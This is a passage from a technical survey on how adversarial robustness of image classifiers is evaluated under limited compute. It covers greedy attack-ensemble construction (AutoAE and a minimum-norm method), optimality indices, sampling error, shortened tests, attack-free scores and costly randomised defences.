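An evaluator limited to 4,000 queries per image has to decide which attacks to run and how many queries to give each one. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack using their own judgement. Other researchers have since treated the choice as an optimisation problem, looking for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation among a pool of attacks.

Trying every possible division of the budget soon becomes impractical, since 60 possible runs with 11 possible budgets each give more than $10^{62}$ combinations. The methods in this section therefore build an ensemble *greedily*, adding one attack at a time and always choosing the one that gains the most per unit of compute.

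### AutoAE

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduced AutoAE, an early method of this kind. AutoAE designs its ensemble on one defended network. It first runs every attack in the pool on that network and records which images each attack succeeds on after various numbers of steps. It can then calculate any ensemble's success rate from these records without running the attacks again.

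Let $F(A)$ again be the share of images that ensemble $A$ breaks. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack $a$ and number of steps $t$ with the highest gain per step:

$$\frac{F(A \cup \{(a,t)\}) - F(A)}{t}$$

AutoAE stops adding attacks when no addition would break another image, or when the best addition would exceed the limit on total steps. If the finished ensemble contains the same attack twice, AutoAE keeps only the longer run.

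An invented example has six images and three attacks, each of which can run for 10 or 50 steps. The last three columns show how many new images each option would break per step.

| Option | Images it breaks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, 10 steps | 1, 2 | **0.20** | | |
| J, 50 steps | 1, 2, 3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| K, 10 steps | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| K, 50 steps | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.08 | **0.04** | |
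| M, 10 steps | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M, 50 steps | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.02** |

In the first round, J with 10 steps breaks two images, or 0.20 images per step, so AutoAE adds it. K with 50 steps now breaks only two new images, or 0.04 per step, but this is the highest remaining gain, so AutoAE adds K next. It then adds M, which breaks image 5. No option breaks image 6, so AutoAE stops with five images broken and 110 steps used.

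The short run of J adds nothing to the final score, because K also breaks images 1 and 2. K and M alone would break the same five images in 100 steps. With a limit of 100 steps, the greedy rule would stop after J and K with four images broken, because adding M would take the total to 110. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest letting AutoAE remove or swap attacks it has already chosen.

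Running J first can still save computation. If the evaluator drops each image once an attack has broken it, the three attacks take $6 \times 10 + 4 \times 50 + 2 \times 50 = 360$ steps over the six images. K and M alone take $6 \times 50 + 2 \times 50 = 400$ steps.

### What the guarantee promises

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far greedy selection can fall short of the best ensemble. Suppose AutoAE's ensemble uses $T$ steps, and let $F^*$ be the highest success rate that any ensemble from the same pool could reach in $T$ steps. Let $\Delta_j$ be the difference between $F^*$ and the success rate of AutoAE's ensemble before the $j$-th addition.

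Adding the whole of the best ensemble would close this gap in $T$ steps, at an average rate of at least $\Delta_j / T$ per step. Because of diminishing returns, at least one attack in the best ensemble must gain that much per step when added alone. AutoAE picks the option with the highest rate, so an addition of $t_j$ steps leaves

$$\Delta_{j+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{t_j}{T}\right)\Delta_j$$

The steps $t_j$ add up to $T$, so the product of these factors leaves a gap of at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of $F^*$. AutoAE therefore reaches at least 63% of the best possible success rate. A second result applies when total steps are unlimited, and bounds the average number of steps AutoAE needs to break an image at four times the minimum.

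A guarantee of 63% is weak for robustness evaluation. If the best ensemble would break half the images, AutoAE might break only 31.6% and so report 68.4% robust accuracy instead of 50%. The guarantee also applies only to the design network and the images used there, and it compares AutoAE only with ensembles that use the same number of steps. In the example with a limit of 100 steps, AutoAE used 60, and no ensemble could have broken more than four images in 60 steps, but the guarantee does not cover the 40 steps left over.

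### Results on 45 defences

The case for AutoAE therefore depends on how its ensembles perform on networks that weren't used to build them. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for $\ell_\infty$ and one for $\ell_2$, each with 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a single adversarially trained network. The $\ell_\infty$ network ranked only 49th on its leaderboard, and the $\ell_2$ network ranked 14th. Each ensemble was limited to 1,000 steps, or about 2,000 queries if each step takes two passes. Both contained APGD with two different losses and MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at the wrong classes in turn.

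Liu and colleagues then ran these ensembles unchanged on 45 of the leading defences on RobustBench in January 2022. They measured a robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's on all 45, and on 29 of them AutoAE's ensembles gave the lowest accuracy yet measured. On one defence, an ensemble from an earlier automatic method by Mao and colleagues, who had built a separate attack sequence for each defence, gave an accuracy 0.02 points lower than AutoAE's.

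Most of the improvements over AutoAttack were small. On 19 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences under $\ell_\infty$, the difference was between 0.01 and 0.17 percentage points. Under $\ell_2$, the two scores were identical on 11 of 15 defences. The gains were larger on the five ImageNet networks, at 0.18 to 1.44 points. The score for one $\ell_2$ defence dropped by 3.28 points, which is hard to explain when no other score in that group dropped by more than 0.10.

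Another figure, the 46.3% robust accuracy that Liu and colleagues reported for the leading CIFAR-10 defence, is probably a mistake. They obtained it with an ensemble designed specifically for that defence, which had 66.53% robust accuracy under their general ensemble and 66.58% under AutoAttack. The new ensemble combined four standard attacks and used only 664 steps. Two of the four, APGD-CE and FAB, have close counterparts in AutoAttack, so the other two would have to account for nearly all of the 20-point difference.

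### Robustness at every size of change

AutoAE chooses attacks by their success at a single $\varepsilon$. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method that chooses them by their results across all sizes of change. They use minimum-norm attacks. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest successful change found for image $x$, and is zero for an image the network already gets wrong, then the measured robust accuracy at any $\varepsilon$ is

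$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[d(x) > \varepsilon]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Plotting $\rho$ against $\varepsilon$ gives the *robustness curve*, which starts at the accuracy on unaltered images and falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. The curves of two defences can cross, in which case the ranking of the defences depends on $\varepsilon$.

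When several attacks run on the same images, the evaluator keeps the smallest change any of them found for each image. If every attack in the pool runs with its full budget, the resulting curve is the *attack frontier*. It is the lowest curve the pool can produce, but still an upper bound on the network's true robustness.

### The Attack Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues judge an ensemble by how close its curve comes to this frontier. They take their measure from AttackBench, the benchmark in which Cinà and colleagues compared attack implementations. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the size at which the frontier reaches zero, the *Attack Optimality Index* of attack $a$ on one network is

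$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_{*}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

Here $\rho_a$ is the attack's curve and $\rho_*$ is the frontier. The product $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$. The index compares how much of this area the attack removes with how much the frontier removes. It is 1 if the attack matches the frontier everywhere and 0 if it never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$.

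In this invented example of the calculation, a network classifies four unaltered images correctly, and two attacks find changes of the following sizes, in units of 1/255.

| Image | First attack | Second attack | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Area under the curve up to 8 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Index | 92% | 85% | 100% |

The frontier reaches zero at 8, so $\varepsilon_0 = 8$. The area under each curve is the average size of the changes, with the first attack's 10 counted as 8. The first attack scores $(8 - 5)/(8 - 4.75)$, or 92%. Running both attacks would score 100%.

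Cinà and colleagues allowed each implementation at most 2,000 queries per image and averaged its index over several networks. No attack matched the frontier throughout. The best average on CIFAR-10 was 97.6% under $\ell_\infty$, 93.2% under $\ell_1$ and 92.9% under $\ell_2$, so combining attacks should help most under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$.

The choice of software library also matters when queries are limited. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues found, for example, that APGD's index under $\ell_1$ was 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. APGD looks for errors at a fixed $\varepsilon$, so AttackBench had to run it at different values to find the smallest successful change. The weaker version started from five random points instead of one and ran out of queries before trying the smaller values of $\varepsilon$.

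Scionis and colleagues avoid these repeated runs with APGD$_{min}$, a minimum-norm version of APGD. It lowers $\varepsilon$ when it has found an adversarial example and raises it when it has not, so a single run can search for the smallest change.

### Ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries

The pool contains seven attacks, and three to six of them support each norm. Scionis and colleagues ran each attack without a target and against each of the nine likeliest wrong classes. If an attack allowed random starting points, they also ran it from five of them. Each run lasted 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, and they recorded the smallest change found so far after every 10 queries.

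Their greedy rule then chooses among these runs and gives each chosen run 100 to 1,000 queries. In each round, it makes the change with the largest gain in the average index per added query. If it extends a run from 100 to 500 queries, it counts only the additional 400, whereas AutoAE counts the longer run in full. A random restart can receive queries only if the ordinary run of the same attack has some, and a targeted run can't receive more than the run against the next likelier class. Scionis and colleagues describe the procedure as a heuristic and do not prove a guarantee like AutoAE's.

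They designed the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. The table shows how the $\ell_\infty$ ensembles divide their queries. FMN and PDPGD are two older minimum-norm attacks, and the last two rows show versions of APGD$_{min}$ that use cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
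| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| APGD$_{min}$, cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| APGD$_{min}$, logits ratio | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |

Each ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same runs later. Random restarts use 8,700 of the 12,000 queries in the largest ensemble, while targeted runs use only 100. AutoAttack can use 4,500 queries per image on targeted attacks.

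The selection worked about as well on new networks as on those used to design it, with the average index differing by less than 0.4 percentage points. Raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries helped more under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ than under $\ell_\infty$. On the 13 test networks, the average index rose from 97.8% to 98.9% under $\ell_1$, from 98.8% to 99.6% under $\ell_2$, and from 99.3% to 99.6% under $\ell_\infty$.

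### Comparing the ensembles with AutoAttack

The largest ensemble equalled or beat AutoAttack's index over whole curves on all 13 test networks under $\ell_1$, 12 under $\ell_2$ and 10 under $\ell_\infty$. Scionis and colleagues drew AutoAttack's curves by joining its scores at ten values of $\varepsilon$ with straight lines. This adds some error to the comparison, and several of the differences under $\ell_\infty$ are below 0.2 points.

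The results are less favourable at the single $\varepsilon$ that AutoAttack normally uses for each norm. The table shows the number of test networks on which each ensemble left robust accuracy at or below AutoAttack's. The second column gives the average of the query counts that Scionis and colleagues recorded for AutoAttack on the same networks.

| Norm | AutoAttack's average queries | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
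|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1,565 | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| $\ell_2$ | 4,322 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 5,062 | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

AutoAttack never used more than 7,006 queries per image on these networks, so the largest ensemble always took more computation. Under $\ell_1$, even the smallest ensemble took more, because AutoAttack's highest count was 3,682. An evaluator who needs only one $\ell_1$ score would therefore use more than twice AutoAttack's average computation by running an ensemble, and would usually get a weaker result.

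Under $\ell_\infty$, the most studied norm, the ensembles tied with AutoAttack on four networks and beat it by 0.2 points on one. AutoAttack did better on the remaining eight, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. One possible reason is that the $\ell_\infty$ ensembles had no targeted runs, and targeted APGD adds the most of any AutoAttack stage after the first. Another is that the greedy rule selected attacks for their results at every $\varepsilon$, while AutoAttack uses all its computation at one.

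The $\ell_2$ results look much stronger, with an average gain of 1.5 points for the largest ensemble. However, none of the 13 test networks had been trained specifically to resist $\ell_2$ changes. Twelve had been adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes and one against $\ell_0$ changes, which alter only a few pixels. Four of the design networks had been trained against $\ell_2$ changes, and the largest ensemble tied with AutoAttack on three of these and did 0.1 points worse on the fourth. The ensemble may therefore have little advantage on the networks that people would normally submit to an $\ell_2$ leaderboard.

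AutoAttack takes fewer queries than the ensemble at a single $\varepsilon$, but more when an evaluator wants the whole curve. The ensemble's 12,000 queries give the robust accuracy at every $\varepsilon$, whereas nine AutoAttack runs at different values would take nearly four times as many, by the earlier estimate.

An evaluator interested in only one $\varepsilon$ could also reduce the number of queries the ensemble uses by dropping each image once an attack succeeds on it, as AutoAttack does. But the images that survive every attack would still need all 12,000 queries. On a network with 67.8% robust accuracy, those images alone would bring the average to about 8,100 queries per image, compared with 6,691 for AutoAttack.

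### Rejecting a weak defence early

Evaluators can save more when they only want to know whether a new defence beats an existing one. A robustness curve can only fall as testing continues, because more queries can reveal smaller successful changes but can't undo those already found. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is entirely below the existing defence's curve after 12,000, it will stay below, so the evaluator can skip the remaining 8,000 queries per image.

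Scionis and colleagues illustrate this with two CIFAR-10 defences under $\ell_\infty$. The established one kept 66.7% accuracy at 8/255 after 12,000 queries, while the candidate had already fallen to 36.0% after 4,000. The candidate's accuracy curve was also lower at every other perturbation size. If the curves had been close or had crossed, the evaluator would have continued to 8,000 or 12,000 queries.

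The same reasoning works for any attack, including AutoAttack at a single $\varepsilon$. An evaluator could run only its first stage, which takes about 200 queries per image, and stop if accuracy is already below the rival's final score. With a gap of 30 points, that stage would very probably have been enough to reject the candidate at 8/255. The 4,000-query test is useful for comparing the defences at every perturbation size.

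Early rejection relies on an accurate test of the rival, because it shows only that the candidate cannot overtake the rival's *measured* curve. If the rival masks its gradients, that curve may be far too high, and the evaluator could reject a candidate that is actually more robust.

It also helps less at the top of a leaderboard, where the curves are close together. Even there, the smallest ensemble may be enough to rank the defences. Scionis and colleagues ranked all their networks by the area under the curve for each combination of two datasets and four norms. In six of the eight rankings, the order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

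### What the pool leaves out

Scionis and colleagues and AutoAE both use pools that contain only gradient-based attacks, so neither method can choose Square. Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensembles do not give faithful results for defences that mask gradients.

Adding Square to the pool might not solve the problem. On ordinary robust networks, Square breaks almost no images that gradient-based attacks miss, so a greedy rule tuned on such networks would give it few queries or none. The design set would also have to include defences that mask gradients. Even then, because the rule maximises an average, it could give too few queries to an attack that matters a great deal for only one network in the set.

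The index cannot detect such a gap because it measures an attack only against the rest of the pool. If masked gradients defeat every attack in the pool, the frontier will be too high, and an ensemble can score nearly 100% while missing most of the adversarial examples. Adding a stronger attack would lower both the frontier and the index of every existing ensemble.

The query limits also exclude the computation needed to design the ensembles. Under $\ell_\infty$, the pool has four attacks if the two versions of APGD$_{min}$ count separately, and 15 runs of each at 1,000 queries come to 60,000 queries per image. For 1,000 images on each of 17 networks, the total is about a billion queries, enough to test 85 networks with the largest ensemble. Other evaluators can use the published ensembles without repeating this work. To add a new attack, they need to run only that attack on the 17 networks,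 which would take about 255 million queries at 15 runs per image.

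## What evaluators leave out to save compute

Evaluators who lack the compute for the standard test often shorten it by using fewer images, fewer steps or fewer attacks, and most test only one perturbation size under one norm. Using fewer images adds random error, which can raise or lower the score. Using a weaker attack can only inflate the score, because it misses adversarial examples, and adding images does not correct this.

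### Fewer images

Suppose an evaluator picks $n$ images at random and the attacks leave a share $r$ of them correctly classified. The standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

About 95% of such samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the score the same attacks would give on an unlimited supply of similar images. The table shows this margin for $r = 0.6$, where AutoAttack takes about 5,900 queries per image by the earlier formula.

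| Images | 95% margin | AutoAttack queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | 5.9 million |
| 2,500 | ±1.9 points | 15 million |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | 59 million |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 points | 5.9 billion |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. The differences evaluators care about are often much smaller than these margins. When Xie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten leading CIFAR-10 networks, seven of the nine gaps between adjacent networks in the ranking were below one point. A test on 1,000 images could easily rank such networks in the wrong order.

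The margin of error is smaller if the evaluator only wants to predict a leaderboard score on a fixed test set. For a random quarter of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, it falls from ±1.9 to ±1.7 points, because the sample already contains a quarter of the images that determine the score. Testing all 10,000 leaves no sampling error, although the score may still not hold for new images.

### Comparing attacks on the same images

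These margins would make it impossible to detect a difference of a few tenths of a point between two attacks if each ran on its own sample. Evaluators avoid the problem by running both attacks on the same images. Most images then give the same result under both and cancel out. If attack A alone breaks a share $b$ of the images and attack B alone breaks a share $c$, the difference between their scores is $b - c$, and its standard error is

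$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For example, suppose that on the same 1,000 images, A breaks four that B misses, and B breaks one that A misses. The difference is 0.3 points, with a margin of ±0.44. If A and B were run on separate samples of 1,000 images, the margin would be ±4.3 points. The shared sample is still too small to show that A is generally stronger, but the same proportions on 10,000 shared images would be enough, with a margin of ±0.14.

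Using the same images helps less when comparing two defences, because different networks fail on different images. If two networks gave different results on 10% of 10,000 images, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about ±0.6 points, which is larger than the 0.4-point gap between the top two networks in Xie and colleagues' test.

Because different attacks break many of the same images, evaluators can also run a fast attack on every image and the expensive ones on only a sample of the survivors. Suppose the fast attack uses 200 queries per image and fails to break 60.3% of 10,000 test images. The evaluator then runs AutoAttack on 500 of the survivors and breaks two. The estimated robust accuracy on the test set is about 60.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from sampling of roughly 59.4% to 60.3%. The two steps take about 7 million queries, compared with 59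 million for AutoAttack on the whole test set.

Even without the second step, a fast attack on many images can be the better use of a small compute budget. PMA, the 100-step single attack, needs about 2 million queries for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a third of what AutoAttack needs for 1,000. Its scores on the ten leading networks were at most 0.37 points above AutoAttack's, much less than the ±3-point uncertainty from testing only 1,000 images. But on a network that masks gradients, PMA's score could be tens of points too high, and testing more images would reduce the uncertainty without correcting that error.

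### Fewer steps and fewer attacks

Some evaluators make several cuts at once. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests a random quarter of the CIFAR images. It also cuts the attacks from 100 steps to 40 and leaves out FAB, on the grounds that vulnerable images usually fail early and extra steps rarely break the rest.

Two of the networks also appear in Xie and colleagues' tests with the full AutoAttack, and the error varied more than the author's estimate of half a point suggests. On CIFAR-10, the shortened test scored one network 0.6 points higher and the other about the same. On CIFAR-100, it scored one about the same and the other 0.6 points lower. The lower score probably comes from the choice of images, since weaker attacks cannot explain it. Accuracy on unaltered images, which involves no attack, also differed by up to 1.6 points.

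If Square kept its default of 5,000 attempts, an image that survived would still take more than 5,000 queries, so most of the saving would come from testing fewer images rather than from cutting the steps.

The paper argues that the cuts do not affect comparisons, since every network faced the same settings. That is reasonable for the larger improvements it reports, which reach 5.6 points. But the smallest improvement, on CIFAR-100, is 0.4 points, or about ten images out of 2,500. Even if the two versions of that network had given different results on only 2% of the images, the margin of error would be about ±0.55 points, which is larger than the improvement.

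Equal settings also do not guarantee equal errors. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared 21 training methods, most of them designed to be faster than ordinary adversarial training, and attacked the resulting networks with both PGD and AutoAttack. The table shows average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three training runs for five of the methods.

| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
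|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% |
| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% |
| ELLE | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46% |

Raising PGD from 10 to 50 steps lowered the scores by 0.5 to 2.0 points for every method except ELLE. Switching from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered them by another 2.0 to 6.3 points for 19 methods, and by 13 to 15 points for SSAT and ELLE. An evaluator who saw the PGD scores level off might have concluded that PGD had found nearly all the adversarial examples.

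The errors also changed the ranking. PGD training with weight averaging came eighth under 50-step PGD and first under AutoAttack. SSAT beat plain PGD training by five points under PGD and lost to it by six under AutoAttack. Label smoothing is one possible cause. Pan and Yao say they applied it to every network, and Ma and colleagues found that it can inflate PGD scores.

ELLE's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points under AutoAttack. If two of its three runs gave similar networks, the published averages and standard deviations imply that the third network kept about 37% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only about 3% under AutoAttack. Networks are prone to suddenly losing their robustness in this way during fast training. The constraint-relaxation attack, which Pan and Yao had helped to develop, matched AutoAttack to within 0.2 points on the other 20 methods,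 but by the same calculation, the failed ELLE network kept about 25% accuracy under it.

Short attacks are more defensible when the networks differ greatly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) rated 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including adversarial robustness. It measured robustness with PGD and the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. The robustness score is the geometric mean of the accuracies under the two attacks, divided by the accuracy on unaltered images. A model with 80% accuracy on unaltered images, 20% under FGSM and 5% under PGD would score $\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.05}/0.80$, or 12.5%.

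Hesse and colleagues also report that this measure and AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. Those conclusions compare broad groups, such as adversarially trained and ordinary models, which even a weak attack can separate. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the measure would correctly rank strong defences a few tenths of a point apart. Dividing by normal accuracy can also change which model ranks higher. A model whose accuracy falls from 65% to 45% under attack scores higher than one that falls from 80% to 50%, although it gets fewer attacked images right.

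### One size and one norm

A score at a single $\varepsilon$ gives one point on the robustness curve, and the choice of $\varepsilon$ can decide which defence looks better. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, 17 of the 20 changed rank by at least five places as $\varepsilon$ varied. Under $\ell_\infty$, all ten of their ImageNet models changed rank by at least two places.

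Some of these changes in rank matter little. At very small $\varepsilon$, the ranking is close to that for accuracy on unaltered images, and at very large $\varepsilon$ nearly every network fails, so a few images can move a defence several places. Other changes are substantial. At the usual $\ell_2$ size of 0.5, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and one trained against three norms together kept 58.9%, but the second network was more accurate at larger sizes. Under $\ell_\infty$, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair that changed places in this way beyond the usual size.

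The choice of norm can matter even more. The table shows how five of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences rank under four norms, based on the whole robustness curve. The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many pixels change, however large each change is.

| Trained against | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| $\ell_2$ | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| $\ell_1$ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
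| $\ell_0$ | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The top-ranked model under $\ell_\infty$ kept 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 but only 9.1% at the usual $\ell_1$ size of 12. On ImageNet, however, the same three models stayed in the top four under all four norms. Developers had trained all ten ImageNet models against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, so differences in training norm could not explain the ranking.

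Testing more perturbation sizes and norms multiplies the compute. By the earlier estimate, nine AutoAttack runs at different sizes take about 44,600 queries per image, so repeating them under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ would take about 134,000. That is about 26 times the average number of queries per image for a single $\ell_\infty$ test of the networks Scionis and colleagues held out. Even minimum-norm attacks need a separate run for each norm.

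### Ranking whole curves

To rank defences without choosing an $\varepsilon$, Scionis and colleagues proposed the *Defense Optimality Index*. For each image, they take the smallest successful change found on each network, then keep the largest of these values across the networks. These maxima describe an imaginary network that is as robust on every image as the best real one. They call its robustness curve $\rho_{best}$ the *defence frontier*. If the frontier reaches zero at $\varepsilon_1$, the index of a network with curve $\rho$ is

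$$\mathrm{DOI} = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_1} \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_1} \rho_{best}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

In this invented example, the area under each curve is again the average size of the changes, in units of 1/255.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 4.00 | 4.33 | 6.00 |
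| Index | 67% | 72% | 100% |

B has the higher index because its one very robust image outweighs its two fragile ones, even though at $\varepsilon = 3$ A classifies all three images correctly and B only one. The index gives equal weight to every perturbation size up to $\varepsilon_1$, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single size, but some of those sizes may be too large for the intended threat model. An evaluator who knows which sizes matter in practice should compare the curves over that range.

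The index also depends on which networks are in the pool. A new defence that does better on some images raises the frontier and lowers the index of every existing defence. Stronger attacks can raise a network's index if they lower the frontier more than they lower that network's curve. Under $\ell_0$, one defence's index rose from 60.8% to 64.6% when Scionis and colleagues tripled the query budget. They publish a fixed pool of networks so others can compare new defences with the same frontier.

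Real attackers are not limited to norm-bounded changes either, and can rotate, blur or recolour an image. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each, or 180 tests per model and 2,880 in all. When the attacker could choose the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. A random guess among ten classes is right a tenth of the time, but an attacker with many methods may be able to make a model wrong on almost every image. In his own tests on leading models, Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. An average over many attack types can therefore hide failures that an attack ensemble is meant to expose.

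### A million unfamiliar images

Nearly all of these results come from a few small, familiar test sets. To test ImageNet defences on a larger scale, Xie and colleagues collected a million images from the captioned-image dataset Conceptual Captions. They removed placeholders and meaningless icons, then used a statistical measure to keep the most typical images.

The images have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues measured *relative robustness*, the share of images on which the attack fails to change the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. For the five leading ImageNet models, relative robustness under PMA was above 59% on the ImageNet test set and below 19% on the new images. Xie and colleagues present this as a gap between small-scale and million-scale evaluation.

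Their own supplementary results suggest that the kind of image is a much more likely cause of the 40-point drop than the number of images. On a random sample of 10,000 of the new images, relative robustness under AutoAttack was between 16.3% and 17.6%. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about ±0.7 points, far too small to account for the drop.

Many of the new pictures may show nothing that belongs to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and ran a further test with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. When a classifier has to choose a class for a picture that fits none of its classes, it may rate several as almost equally likely, and a small change can then switch its prediction from one to another. The prediction is unstable, but the switch doesn't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, because no class was correct.

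The ImageNet results provide a rough check. PMA reduced the accuracy of Swin-B, one of the five models, from 76.22% on unaltered images to 54.41%, so 71% of its correct predictions survived the attack. Its relative robustness was above 59%, so the model's wrong predictions survived on at least 4.6% of all images. If the true figure was close to 59%, only about a fifth of its wrong predictions survived. That is similar to the survival rate on the new images, as expected if the model could not classify most of them properly.

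Some of the drop may be a real loss of robustness on recognisable objects in unfamiliar settings. Evaluators could check this by labelling a few hundred of the new images that clearly show an ImageNet class and measuring ordinary robust accuracy on them. With 400 images, the margin of error would be at most ±5 points, small enough to distinguish 20% from 55%.

The million images do make small differences measurable. On the sample of 10,000, the five models' scores under AutoAttack were within 1.3 points of one another. Their order differed from their ImageNet ranking, but sampling error could explain some of the changes. With a million images, the margin of error shrinks to less than 0.1 points. That precision is useful only if the attack is strong enough. On the sample, a defence that mixes two classifiers kept 29.5% accuracy under PGD, well ahead of the other four models, but only 16.6%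 under AutoAttack, which placed it third.

### Scores that need no attack

The most drastic economy is to leave out the attack altogether. *RDI* (2025) proposes the Robustness Difference Index, which an evaluator can calculate from unaltered images alone. The evaluator passes each image through the network once, records the output of the second-to-last layer as a list of numbers, and groups the lists by the class that the network predicts. IntraD is the average distance from the lists in a group to the group's centre, averaged over all classes. InterD is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. The score is

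$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{\mathrm{InterD} - \mathrm{IntraD}}{\max(\mathrm{InterD},\, \mathrm{IntraD})}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. If the class centres lie on average 6 units from the common centre and the images lie 4 units from their own class centres, the score is $(6-4)/6$, or 0.33. The reasoning is that an image in a tight, well-separated group is further from the boundary with another class, so an attacker has to change it more.

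The calculation took about a thirtieth of the time of a PGD test, and its designers report a strong correlation with how often attacks succeeded. But those attacks were weak, so the correlation may not hold for stronger ones. On CIFAR-10, PGD could change each colour value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a value by at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the limit. Square had 200 attempts instead of the 5,000 it has in AutoAttack.

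Talluri uses the index to screen models before running attacks that need more compute, and tests it with a more demanding comparison. He reports that the index and AutoAttack ranked CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench similarly, with a *Kendall's τ* of at least 0.81. This statistic is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a value of 0.81 means that the rankings disagree on about one pair in ten, or roughly four of the 45 pairs among ten models.

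The index also ignores how quickly a change to the image can close the gap between two classes, which MALT takes into account. It measures only how far apart the groups are inside the network. Two networks could have equally well-separated groups, yet a tiny change in the pixels could move an image much further inside one than inside the other. The index ignores $\varepsilon$ and the norm as well, so it gives the same value for threat models under which the ranking of defences may be reversed.

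RDI gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy. It produces no adversarial examples to check, and developers who trained networks to raise it might separate the groups without making the networks harder to attack. It is most useful early in development, when researchers have hundreds of candidate networks and want to choose a few dozen to attack. Because RDI ranks about one pair of networks in ten in the wrong order, they should also keep networks that score just below the cutoff.

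## Defences that are expensive to attack

Some defences limit how thoroughly evaluators can test them, because computing a single gradient takes hundreds or thousands of passes through a network. A defence may behave randomly, so an attacker has to average over many passes. It may clean each image with a generative model that runs dozens of steps, or solve an optimisation problem every time it classifies an image. Some do all three. Developers have often tested such defences with weak attacks, and several reported robust accuracies have later fallen by more than 20 points.

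### How the cost multiplies

A randomised defence draws new random numbers $\omega$ for each input, so the gradient changes from one pass to the next. Attackers handle this with *expectation over transformation* (EoT), which averages the gradient over $K$ passes:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(f(x, \omega_k),\, y\big)$$

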